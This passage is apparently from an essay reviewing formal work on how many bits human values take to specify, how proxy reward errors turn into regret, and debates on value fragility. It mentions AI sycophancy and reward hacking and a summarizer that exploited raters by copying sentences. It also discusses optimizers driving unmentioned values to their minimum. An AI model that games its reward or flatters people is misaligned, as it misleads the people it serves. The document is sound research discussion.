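Both results depend on the profiles being separated. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends Fano's inequality to guesses that only need to be within some distance of the truth. If one answer could be close enough for as many as 2⁶⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ profiles, the relevant uncertainty falls from 100 bits to 40, and the inequality no longer rules out success with 50 bits of feedback.

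In one of Cao's examples, a large M gives only a low floor on the loss. Ten items can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, so identifying someone's exact ranking takes about 22 bits. The loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order, and two rankings may differ in just one of the 45 pairs, so L is only 1/45. With 10 bits of feedback, the floor is about 1%. Choosing a smaller set of rankings that differ more might raise the floor, but the length of an exact description doesn't determine it.

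Cao infers that collecting more labels can't push the risk below the floor. The theorem doesn't establish this for an AI learning one fixed set of values, because the AI in the theorem sees only one feedback signal. Two independent 50-bit signals about the same profile could together carry 100 bits, and the floor would then be zero. Cao's analysis of larger datasets assumes that the true values are drawn afresh for each sample, so earlier labels give no information about the next case. More labels would also be useless if people didn't know the missing part of their own values and every label repeated the same incomplete judgment, but whether people are in that position is an empirical question.

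Cao pairs the floor with an upper limit on risk that depends on the same capacity. Written in terms of C, this limit exceeds the worst possible loss once C is above about 2.9 bits, so it doesn't constrain risk in the 50-bit case. Cao also suggests that an AI may start fitting quirks of the feedback channel once it has used up the real information in the feedback. This could explain sycophancy, where an AI tells people what they want to hear, and reward hacking, where it scores well without doing what people intended. This may be right, but Cao leaves measuring the capacity of real feedback to future work, so nobody can yet check whether real systems are near the floor.

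### Agreement on many objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies a conversation instead of a one-way channel. N agents, some human and some AI, discuss M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective is a score between 0 and 1 that depends on which of K possible states the world is in (Nayebi writes D for K). The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, on every objective, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

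The main bounds are below, without constant factors. ν is the distance between the agents' initial beliefs, and is zero if they start with the same beliefs.

| What the bound covers | Communication |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Lower bound if the agents' final beliefs stay about as close as their initial ones | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Lower bound for a class of methods in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually | MN² (Kν + log(1/ε)) bits |
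| Upper bound, from an explicit algorithm | MN²K + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

The lower bounds hold for the hardest cases Nayebi could construct, so easier cases may need less. These bounds grow in proportion to the number of objectives but only logarithmically as the error shrinks, just like the count for a list of weights. The upper bound is much more sensitive to the error, since halving ε multiplies its second term by four. Nayebi describes the bounds as closely matched up to polynomial terms, which can be huge. For two agents, five objectives, 1,000 states and ε = δ = 0.1, the general lower bound is about 11 bits, while the upper bound is on the order of 160 million messages.

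*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version, gives a full proof of the general lower bound. Each agent holds a private random number, and the objective depends on the sum of these numbers. For two agents to agree, one has to send the other at least log₂((1 − δ)/2ε) bits. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, that is about 5.5 bits, and each halving of ε adds one more. Nayebi then adds up the bits over every pair of agents, which gives the N² in the bound.

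That last step seems doubtful, because the same bits can serve many pairs. The agents could all send rounded versions of their numbers to one agent, who adds them up and sends everyone the total. For 100 agents and the same tolerances, this takes fewer than 3,000 bits, whereas adding up the bits for every pair gives about 27,000. The number of bits in this construction appears to grow roughly in proportion to N, not N². The dependence on M and ε doesn't rely on that step.

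Nayebi infers that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable". The general lower bound alone doesn't imply this. For one person, one AI and 10,000 objectives, it comes to about 55,000 bits at the tolerances above, or 7 kilobytes. The bound becomes impossibly large only if the number of objectives is astronomical. In a summary for a wider audience, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi gives the example of a separate objective for every state of the world. Values would then resemble an arbitrary function with no structure to exploit, but the theorem doesn't show that human values are like that. Nayebi advises aiming for a small set of objectives, such as deferring to people and preserving the off switch, which may be good advice even if encoding the full set is feasible.

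Agreement in this framework also doesn't mean that the AI has the right values. All the agents revise their expectations, so they could agree because the humans have adopted the AI's mistaken view. The tolerance ε measures how far apart their expectations are, not how much harm would follow from acting on them.

Other inferences concern agents with limited computing power. In one example, the upper bound on the number of steps two such agents need with a single objective is vastly larger than the number of atoms in the universe. That bound is for a particular algorithm, and a better one might be far faster. Nayebi also proves a lower bound for sampling methods: if two agents' beliefs differ only about something extremely rare, they need an enormous number of samples to discover the difference. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, but the theorem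 supports a narrower claim, that sampling alone will miss some rare disagreements. The harm depends on how bad those rare states are and whether the AI seeks them out.

People also disagree about whether pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text, already supplies the bits needed to specify human values. If values are complex but a model can work most of them out from the text, people only have to supply a short pointer to what it has learned. Defenders of the bound reply that a pointer is an index into a large space of possibilities, and that building the index means resolving the same ambiguity during pretraining, so the bits are still needed. Their opponents can accept this and still say that the bits are easy to obtain, since a training set of 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) contains something like 10¹⁵ bits, compared with 55,000 in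 the example above.

The two sides mostly count different things. One counts all the information that has to reach the AI, and the other counts only what people have to provide deliberately after pretraining. The second number can be far smaller, but it isn't zero. Even if a model can represent a million different value systems, specifying which one it should act on still takes about 20 bits. Text written by people with many different aims may describe all of those systems well without providing those 20 bits.

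### What the receiver can already distinguish

Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, makes what the receiver already knows part of the calculation. Two agents share the same history of observations, but the one with more memory can tell more histories apart. If the sender distinguishes |A| kinds of history and the receiver only |B|, the critical rate is

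R_crit = log₂|A| − log₂|B| bits per step,

assuming that all kinds come up equally often. For example, a sender that distinguishes 781 kinds and a receiver that distinguishes 289 have a critical rate of about 1.43 bits per step.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the receiver lumps together r kinds of history that the sender tells apart. With R bits per step, the sender has only 2ᴿ messages, so if r exceeds 2ᴿ, the receiver must treat at least two kinds the same way even though the sender intends different responses. Nixon's theorem states that the distortion is then at least c, the smallest difference in intent between any two kinds that the receiver merges. The proof in the appendix supports a weaker lower bound, c multiplied by the probability of a confusion. If the merged group comes up in only one step in a hundred, the guaranteed distortion is at most c/100.

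Nixon tested the idea on small simulated problems. In Tiger, an agent has to use unreliable sounds to work out which of two doors hides a tiger. In RockSample, a rover inspects rocks that may be valuable.

| Problem | Kinds of history distinguished (sender, receiver) | Critical rate (bits per step) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 31, 15 | 1.05 | Above 0.3 below the critical rate, under 0.02 at 3 bits |
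| RockSample | 40, 7 | 3, after rounding up | Above 0.73 below the critical rate, 0.52 above it |
| Five-state chain | 781, 289 | 1.43 | Falls quickly once the rate passes about 1.4 |

Passing the critical rate helped in each case, but it didn't guarantee a good result, as RockSample shows. In another experiment on the five-state chain, Nixon lengthened the task from two steps to five while tightening the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.08. The lowest whole numbers of bits per step that met the tolerance were 5, 8, 10 and 12, far above the critical rates of 0.43, 0.79, 1.43 and 2.29. They are exactly the numbers of bits needed to give every possible history of observations its own label (for 31, 156, 781 and 3,906 histories). With Nixon's codes, then, accepting some error saved no bits compared with an exact description, though better codes might have done so.

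The distribution of histories also made a large difference. When the agents acted at random in the chain, the uncertainty left after accounting for the receiver's knowledge was 0.29 bits per step instead of 1.43, because some histories were much more common than others. When the agents acted nearly optimally, it was 0.08 bits per step.

Nixon describes the applications to real AI as qualitative. In one of them, training on human preferences, each comparison between two answers conveys at most one bit. Nixon predicts that the number of comparisons needed will grow in proportion to the gap in capacity between human and AI, and logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks. But the theorem is about a more capable sender and a less capable receiver, such as an AI explaining itself to a person. In preference feedback the human is the sender, and if the human distinguishes fewer kinds of history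 than the AI, the formula gives no positive critical rate. The theorem may therefore be more useful for understanding how well people can oversee an AI than for estimating how many comparisons it needs to learn their values.

Nobody can yet calculate the critical rate for a real person and a real language model, because nobody knows how many kinds of history either can distinguish. The rate would probably also be too high, because it counts every distinction the receiver misses, including those that don't affect value. Nixon proposes merging kinds of history whose values differ by less than some chosen amount, which would reintroduce a tolerance.

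## Closeness of the specification and loss in the outcome

A specification can be almost identical to the true values and still lead to the worst possible outcome. For example, a minus sign in front of an otherwise perfect specification reverses the ranking of the options, so the worst option ranks first.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that led OpenAI's researchers to train a language model towards text with the lowest scores instead of the highest. In the intended setup, people chose the best of several pieces of text, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and training pushed the language model towards text that the reward model scored highly. A penalty for drifting too far from the original language model (the KL penalty) kept the text readable. A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have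 produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural language. Because the instructions had told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when it was continuing an innocent opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

The output was so bad partly because the rest of the specification was good. The reward model had learned what people disliked most, and the language model was fluent enough to write it. Flipping the sign of a random specification would only have produced another random one.

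The wrong bit was also easy to find, since anyone who read a few lines of output would have noticed the problem. The paper suggests letting anyone who rates the text stop the training, as Toyota workers can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

Bits inside a specification differ in importance too. Suppose that a weight of 0.75 takes up eight bits, one for the sign and seven for the binary places after the point. Here is what a single wrong bit does to it:

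| Wrong bit | Weight becomes | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| First binary place | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Fourth binary place | 0.8125 | 0.0625 |
| Seventh binary place | 0.7578 | 0.0078 |

A specification with 100 such weights has 800 bits. Flipping the last bit of every weight corrupts an eighth of the specification but moves no weight by as much as 0.01. If just one sign bit is wrong, however, the optimizer may pursue something that people hate. The share of bits that are correct is therefore a very poor guide to the share of the value that survives. If GreaterWrong's 1,000-byte specification lost 50 bytes, the outcome could keep nearly all of the value or none of it, depending on which bytes were lost.

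### When the proxy is nearly right about every option

A more useful way to measure closeness is to compare each option's true value with its value under the proxy. Let u(x) be the true value of option x and v(x) its value under the proxy, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Let a be the option with the highest true value and b the option with the highest proxy value.

1. The proxy underrates a by at most ε, so v(a) is at least u(a) − ε.
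2. The optimizer chose b over a, so v(b) is at least v(a).
3. The proxy overrates b by at most ε, so u(b) is at least v(b) − ε.
4. Putting these together, u(b) is at least u(a) − 2ε, so the regret is at most 2ε.

If Niel's assistant judged the worth of every bike to within 5 points, the one she bought would be at most 10 points worse than the best. She could lose the full 10 points if she rated a bike worth 100 and a bike worth 90 both at 95, then bought the worse one.

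If the proxy scores each step of a long task instead, the regret is at most 2ε per step. When each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, an endless task has the same total weight as 100 full steps, so the total regret is at most 200ε.

The bound holds for any number of options, values of any complexity and an optimizer of any ability. Requiring a small ε is stricter than necessary, because only comparisons between options affect the choice. An assistant who overrated every bike by 50 points would have a large ε and still buy the best one.

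### Options that nobody has examined

The weak point is the requirement that the proxy be accurate for every option. Suppose a million options have true values ranging from 0 to 100, and the proxy rates all of them correctly except one, which is worth 0 but rated 101. The proxy's average error is about 0.0001, but the optimizer picks the misrated option, and the regret is 100. Someone who checked the proxy on 10,000 randomly chosen options would have a 99% chance of finding no error.

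*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) raises this problem for reward functions that an AI learns from data. A reward function scores each step the AI takes. Testing a learned reward function on a set of examples can only show that it is accurate for similar examples. Optimizing it moves the AI towards different situations, where the learned function may no longer match the true reward.

The average error does guarantee low regret if it is small enough relative to the share of test cases that the rarest option makes up. Call the average error e and that share q. The errors on the truly best option and on the chosen option each count towards the average with a weight of at least q, so their sum can't exceed e/q, and neither can the regret. With a million equally common options, the average error of about 0.0001 gives a limit of 101 points, almost exactly the regret in the example.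 Guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 point would take an average error of one millionth of a point.

Any average error above zero can therefore hide a ruinous option, if that option is rare enough in the test cases. If the AI can reach an option that never appears in the test cases, the average error gives no guarantee at all. Real systems have far more than a million options. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ texts of 100 words, so nobody could measure an average error small enough to rule out a ruinous one.

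The same dependence on the largest error appears in best-of-N selection, a common way of using reward models. A language model writes N answers, and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives an upper limit on the regret that grows with the reward model's largest error on any answer. This limit allows a large loss but doesn't guarantee one, because the system might never sample the answer with the large error, although stronger optimization makes sampling it more likely.

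*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* also describes a much milder case of an option that nobody had thought about. The researchers trained a model to summarize forum posts and news articles. They told the people judging the summaries to mark down inaccurate or repetitive ones but didn't mention copying, and copied text is very easy to check for accuracy. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for the posts and 98% for the news. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. The researchers had wanted something less mechanical, but the summaries were accurate in 26 of 30 cases for the posts and 29 of 30 for the news, against 6 of 30 for each before the training. Optimizing an imperfect proxy produced dull summaries here, far from the worst possible output.

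The derivation of the 2ε bound also suggests a weaker condition that might be easier to meet. Suppose the proxy never overrates any option by more than 1 point, and it underrates one option worth 95 out of 100 by at most 1. The option the optimizer picks must then have a rating of at least 94 and a true value of at least 93, even if the proxy severely underrates every other good option. A specification like this could be quite short, since it only has to describe a few good futures and give everything else a low rating. However, the optimizer would give up good options that don't resemble the ones described. The specification also has to define resemblance, which again requires a measure of distance.

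### Distances that track regret

An AI's behavior can also be a misleading guide to whether it has learned the right reward function. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C. An agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B will still go to A, so it looks perfectly trained. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent will go to C, which the user likes least.

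One could instead compare the numbers in the two reward functions directly, by treating each function as a point in space and measuring the straight line between them. Here is what that gives when an agent chooses between an apple and a banana:

| True reward (apple, banana) | Proxy (apple, banana) | Straight-line distance | Choice under the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 200, 100 | 221 | Apple, the better fruit |
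| 0.02, 0.01 | −0.02, −0.01 | 0.045 | Banana, the worse fruit |

Skalse and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which behaviour is better, but can make the distance between the original and rescaled reward functions as large as one likes. A tiny reward function and its negative can be as close as one likes, yet they rank behaviours in opposite orders. Measuring the distance between the weights of two neural networks has further problems. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's output.

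Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores differences that can't affect the best policy. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Multiplying the rewards is one such difference. Another is potential shaping, which works roughly like paying an agent 10 points to enter a room and taking 10 back when it leaves, with an adjustment for later rewards counting less. EPIC first converts both reward functions to a standard form without any shaping. It then takes the correlation ρ between them over some chosen mix of steps, the coverage distribution, and computes

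distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Two reward functions that differ only by positive scaling and shaping have a distance of 0, while two unrelated ones have a distance of about 0.71. A reward function and its negative have a distance of 1, the largest possible, so a sign error counts as a serious mistake under this measure, as it should.

Gleave and colleagues prove that optimizing the proxy instead of the true reward R leads to a regret of at most

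16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true rewards and γ is how much each step counts compared with the one before. K measures how well the coverage distribution includes the steps that the two best policies would actually take. If either policy takes a step that the coverage distribution leaves out, no finite K works and there's no bound. This is the problem of the unexamined option again. Spreading the coverage evenly over all steps avoids it, but then K can be as large as the number of possible steps.

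The guarantee can be very weak. A small problem with 32 situations and 4 actions has 4,096 possible steps. With K = 4,096 and γ = 0.95, the limit on regret is about 1.3 million times ‖R‖ times the distance. If every reward is 1 or −1, the regret can't exceed 40 anyway, so the theorem adds nothing until the distance falls below about 0.00003. It does prove that the regret goes to zero as the distance does.

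*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. The paper proposes a distance, DARD, that uses knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. However, Skalse and colleagues show that impossible steps can still affect DARD, and they note that it has no bound on regret.

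EPIC distance also gives no lower bound on regret, and Gleave and colleagues explain why no distance could give one in every environment. If an environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies do equally well, so even the worst reward function causes no regret. A distance that bounds regret from both above and below therefore has to depend on the environment.

The STARC distances (for Standardised Reward Comparison) do depend on it. Computing one takes three steps:

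1. Remove any potential shaping, along with any differences that only move reward between the random results of an action without changing the average.
2. Divide each reward function by its size, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

Two reward functions have a distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues express regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. They then prove that, for any finite environment, there are positive constants c and C such that

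c × distance ≤ worst-case regret ≤ C × distance.

EPIC's bound measures the loss relative to the overall size of the rewards, so it can make the loss look small even when someone has lost all the reward they could control. For example, someone might get 1,000 points from the weather whatever they did, and their behaviour might affect only one more point. Losing that point would look like a loss of 0.1%.

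This theorem uses "worst-case regret" in an unusual sense, to mean the largest loss from switching from any policy to another that the proxy rates at least as high, even if neither is the best. The agent that prefers C to B has a positive distance from its user's values because it would approve of a switch from B to C, even though it correctly goes to A.

Skalse and colleagues explain the result geometrically. Policies form a solid shape, each reward function points in some direction, and the best policy is the point of the shape that lies furthest in that direction. The worst-case regret depends on the angle between the two directions. If the shape is a circular disc, elementary trigonometry gives these losses:

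| Angle between true and proxy reward | Loss from the proxy's favourite policy | Largest loss from a switch the proxy accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.008% | 1.7% |
| 10° | 0.8% | 17% |
| 45° | 15% | 71% |
| 90° | 50% | 100% |
| 180° (flipped sign) | 100% | 100% |

Values are not at all fragile on a disc, because small angles cause tiny losses. But the constant C depends on the shape. If the shape is an ellipse that stretches 100 times further in a direction that doesn't affect the true value, an error of 1° loses 25% of the value instead of 0.008%. This is because the proxy gives slight weight to the long direction, where an enormous amount is available. The theorem guarantees that C exists in every finite environment, but not that it's small, and it may be large for an AI with many unusual options.

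Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments. The correlation with the regret of the best policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance computed in a similar way. Measuring size and distance differently raised the STARC correlation to 0.873, but could lower EPIC's to 0.052.

They also estimated distances in Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task too large for an exact calculation. As expected, a shaped version of the true reward came out closest, followed by a reward with a second target, a random reward and the negative of the true reward. But the estimated distance was about 0.9 for the shaped version, whose real distance is 0, and 1.7 for the negative. Estimates this noisy can rank reward functions, but they can't show that one is close enough to the true reward for the upper bound to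 mean much.

Measuring any of these distances also requires the true reward function, which nobody has for human values. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward functions learned by different methods, reasoning that a large cluster of similar ones is more likely to be correct. This helps if the methods make different mistakes. But if they all learn from people who never mark down copying, their reward functions could agree closely and share the same error.

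### Should the dynamics be part of the distance?

The AI safety researchers Alex Turner and John Wentworth have argued about what it means for value to be fragile, in an exchange that began with Katja Grace's doubts that a slightly wrong specification would lose everything. Turner holds that fragility is a measure of sensitivity, meaning how much worse the outcome gets for people when the specification changes a little, given a starting situation and some dynamics. The dynamics include everything that turns a specification into an outcome, such as the kind of optimizer, how quickly it gains power and what people can do about it.

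Turner thinks much of the disagreement comes from people assuming different dynamics without saying so. Someone who expects a single AI to take over suddenly and maximize a fixed utility function will call value fragile, while someone who expects many AI services to improve gradually, with incentives that keep them roughly in line, will disagree. Both could still agree about how far the specification is from the true values. Turner gives the example of recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what people see online. If society had already been good at managing the effects of machine learning when these systems arrived, flaws in their training would have mattered less.

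Wentworth thinks the question of whether value is fragile is missing a distance measure, and he would ask under which measures it is fragile. Two outcomes that seem similar to a person may be far apart in an AI's internal representation, and vice versa. He would leave the dynamics out of the question so that people could study it once and apply the answer to many scenarios, each with its own distance measure. If one AI takes over suddenly, the relevant measure probably depends on what that AI treats as similar. In an economy of AI-run companies, it might depend on profit, so that two outcomes with equal profits count as close even if one includes a poisoned river.

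Turner asked whether the question still needs some dynamics to be well defined. Wentworth replied that once we know which errors a specification contains, it doesn't matter how they got there. They eventually agreed on a more exact version of the question. Let u be the true value of each possible state of the world and u′ the proxy's value, with the dynamics determining which states are reachable. Which errors leave the best reachable state according to u′ nearly the best according to u, for a fairly wide range of limits on what is reachable? Turner accepted this as basically what he had in mind but wasn't sure there were good theorems to find.

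The work on reward functions supports part of each position. The example of a world that jumps around at random favours Turner, because it shows that a distance that ignores dynamics can't bound regret both above and below. But STARC, which includes how the environment responds to actions, does give both bounds, and this is the kind of thing Wentworth was asking for. STARC doesn't cover everything Turner means by dynamics, because its worst case considers any switch of policy that the proxy accepts, whether or not the optimizer is strong enough to find the bad ones.

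### A steep direction and a flat one

Wentworth illustrates the question with a simple model. Near its peak, a smooth value function looks like a rounded hill, which may be steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. (Mathematically, one takes the second-order expansion of u around the best state, and the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives give the steepness in each direction.) Suppose that there are only two directions and that

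true value = 100 − 100x² − 0.01y².

Here x might be how far the oxygen in the air is from its ideal level, and y how far street signs are from their ideal colour. If the proxy has the same shape but puts the peak in the wrong place, an optimizer goes to the wrong peak:

| Proxy's peak (x, y) | Straight-line distance from the true peak | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 25 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 9 |
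| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| (0, 50) | 50 | 25 |

Measured by straight-line distance, errors of the same size can differ in loss by a factor of 10,000, and an error in sign colour must be 100 times larger than one in oxygen to do the same damage. Value is therefore fragile to errors in oxygen but robust to errors in sign colour. If distance is instead √(100x² + 0.01y²), where x is the error in oxygen and y the error in sign colour, the loss is the square of the distance, and all errors of the same size are equally harmful. An AI that treats oxygen levels and sign colours as equally important is in effect using straight-line distance.

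The model also shows how to allocate the bits in a specification. Suppose that x and y could each be anywhere between −10 and 10, and that an error in either may lose at most 1 point. The proxy's value for x must be within 0.1 of the truth, which takes about 6.6 bits. Its value for y only has to be within 10, so 0 is accurate enough and takes no bits.

The loss depends on which states the AI can reach. If the proxy's peak is at (0.5, 0.5), an AI that can change both variables loses about 25 points, but one that can't affect the oxygen loses only 0.0025. In Wentworth's terms, value is robust when the reachable states differ only in flat directions and fragile when they differ in steep ones.

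Limits can also make a harmless error disastrous. A proxy might have its peak in exactly the right place but swap the steep and flat directions. Without limits, the optimizer goes to the true peak and loses nothing. But if x and y must add up to 1, the AI has to deviate from the peak. The best compromise puts almost all of the deviation into the signs and loses about 0.01 points. Optimizing the proxy puts almost all of it into the oxygen and loses about 100 points, the entire value of the peak. This resembles the agent that behaved well only while A was available.

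Wentworth acknowledges that the model has a long list of problems. It describes only the area around one peak, and human values may have many peaks. It also doesn't fit a flipped sign, which turns the peak into a valley and sends the optimizer to the edge of whatever it can reach. Large errors still matter in flat directions, since a deviation of 100 in y would also lose all 100 points.

### Can machine learning find the right distance?

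Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Wentworth that machine learning seems very good at learning distances. Simple hand-written rules for recognizing faces or speech would break easily, but learned ones work well. Wentworth answered that these systems learn distances that are useful for prediction, which may differ from the ones people use. Safety depends on the AI treating two things as similar when a person would, and nobody knows how to write down the human measure of similarity to check this.

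The disagreement was partly about adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a classifier badly wrong. Shah blamed the training data. He thought a system would learn concepts much more like ours if it saw many more images in more conditions, could touch and hear things, and could watch how the world responded to its actions. He didn't claim that the same data would teach it what people value.

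Another participant proposed a test directly relevant to the 2ε bound, which is to find the image that a classifier scores as the most cat-like of all possible images and see whether it looks like a cat. If it does, the future that a learned value function ranks highest might be good too. In related work, researchers have searched for images that most strongly activate parts of a neural network, and an unrestricted search tends to produce noise and meaningless fine patterns. A network can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still give its highest score to an image unlike any photograph. This is only an analogy, but it's what we would expect if errors are small on familiar options and large on some unfamiliar ones.

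Wentworth agreed with Shah that a vision system with rich enough data would learn roughly the human concept of a tree. He gave three reasons not to expect the same for values:

- Values depend partly on what people would want in situations that never happen, so they leave less evidence in the data.
- Trees are physical clusters that help to predict the world, whereas one could in principle predict the world without attributing values to anything in it.
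- People mostly agree on what a tree is, but they disagree about values and even about what values are.

The second reason seems weaker than the others for an AI that learns from people, because it's hard to predict what people will say or buy without some idea of what they want. But a good prediction of what people say they want could still be a poor guide to futures that nobody has described.

Shah conceded that freezing a learned measure of value and then making the AI much more capable would be reasonably likely to go badly. But he expected the AI to keep learning, and he didn't want it to guess people's values and maximize the result. He wanted something more like a personal assistant, who can help without a complete account of their employer's values. Wentworth thought this left the same difficulty, because nobody can define "helping" and "wanting" precisely either.

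Shah and Wentworth finally traced much of their disagreement to different standards. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted a way to verify it. Wentworth compared the problem to designing the world's largest bridge, which an engineer wouldn't go ahead with just because earlier bridges had mostly stayed up. Another participant objected that verification is only a means to a good outcome, and that a system could turn out well even if nobody could check it beforehand. Shah's prediction, if correct, would suggest that a proxy's typical error is small, but the 2ε bound requires a limit on its largest error.

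Wentworth later studied what he calls natural abstractions, which he discusses in the podcast interview AXRP *15* (2022). He hypothesizes that very different minds tend to arrive at many of the same high-level concepts because of how the world is organized. If so, an AI's sense of which things are similar may match ours quite well for objects like trees. This match would help with values only if values can be expressed in those shared concepts, and some human concepts may not be among them.

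## The fragility thesis as a claim about tolerance

On Wentworth's hill, value falls away smoothly in every direction, even the steep ones. Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in *Value is Fragile*, which is that some directions have a cliff. If an optimizer's goals leave out one of certain things, the future it produces will have almost no value, even if its goals include everything else that people care about. He mostly just states this conclusion, and says that a full defence would draw on about 75% of his posts for the blog Overcoming Bias. The argument seems to go like this:

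1. Human value has several dimensions, and more of one doesn't make up for the complete absence of another.
2. For some of these dimensions, a future that has none of it is worth almost nothing, however well it does on the rest.
3. Goals that don't come from human values will very probably leave out at least one of these critical dimensions.
4. Whatever the goals leave out won't come back by itself, because nothing that shapes the future wants it back.
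5. So a future shaped by such goals will very probably be worth almost nothing.

Yudkowsky supports the second premise by imagining three minds that each have nearly all human values. The first lacks boredom, so it finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. The second wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. The third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether the third mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

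He also says that more than one kind of loss could destroy all value on its own, but that not every loss would. If things go right, he expects a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and projects nobody alive today could understand. He therefore tolerates enormous variation in what the inhabitants look like and how they spend their time, but almost none in whether anyone is conscious.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind could repeat one experience endlessly, even though boredom is useful. A mind that explores only because exploring is useful will stop once it has nothing more to gain. A bandit agent that has found the best arm, for example, has no reason to play any other. People keep wanting novelty because evolution turned a useful habit into something they want for its own sake. A mind without that desire has no standard by which replaying one experience would be a mistake, so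 it wouldn't correct itself.

The fourth premise seems to depend most on circumstances. If people with ordinary values still have some control over the future, they can notice what is missing and put it back.

### Cliffs in the distortion measure

Distortion here is the share of achievable value that a specification loses. In these terms, Yudkowsky claims that distortion jumps from near 0 to near 1 when the specification omits a critical dimension. If so, someone who would accept a loss of 10%, or even 80%, can still tolerate almost no error in specifying that dimension.

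This doesn't by itself require many bits. If there were a known list of 20 critical dimensions, saying whether to include each one would take 20 bits. Cliffs require many bits when the dimensions themselves take a long description to define. A bad definition of novelty, for example, could be as ruinous as leaving novelty out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that neither the digits of pi nor random static ever settles into a repeating pattern, but a universe full of either would be no better than endless repetition.

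In all of Yudkowsky's cases, a value is missing entirely. He doesn't discuss a mind with 80% of the human appetite for novelty. Such a mind might well lead a rich but slightly repetitive life.

### Why leaving something out can destroy it

An optimizer that doesn't care about friendship has no obvious reason to get rid of it, but the usual argument is that it would because resources are scarce. As Turner puts it, making the universe even decent by human standards takes resources, and an optimizer with other goals can usually find a use for them that serves those goals better.

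Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this into a theorem about a robot that acts for a person. They assume that:

- The person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another.
- The robot's proxy mentions only some of the attributes, and always favours more of those.
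- The robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get, or rises without limit.

Their simplest result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

This may not be a disaster, because the lowest level might be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is a disaster. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the person. Then a robot that optimizes an incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, however low, provided that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds whether the proxy mentions one attribute out of a hundred or ninety-nine.

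The theorem can hold even when the person's utility is just a sum. Suppose that two goods, x and y, share a budget of 10 units, and each adds 1 − 2^(−amount) to the total. A negative amount might represent pain instead of pleasure. The best split is 5 units each, for a total of 1.94. Here is what happens if the proxy mentions only x:

| Lowest level y can reach | Final x | Final y | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
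| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| −2 | 12 | −2 | −2.0 |
| −5 | 15 | −5 | −30 |
| −10 | 20 | −10 | −1,022 |

If y cannot fall below zero, leaving it out loses about half the value, as one might expect when one of two goods is missing. If y can fall far below zero, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration is much milder than their theorem. A content site cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Its utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the site starts with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being:

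| What the robot does | Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 16 |
| Optimizes revenue and engagement, part of the way | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| Optimizes revenue and engagement to the end | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| Optimizes all four, with weights 10% too high for the first two and 10% too low for the others | 5.5, 5.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 19.9 |

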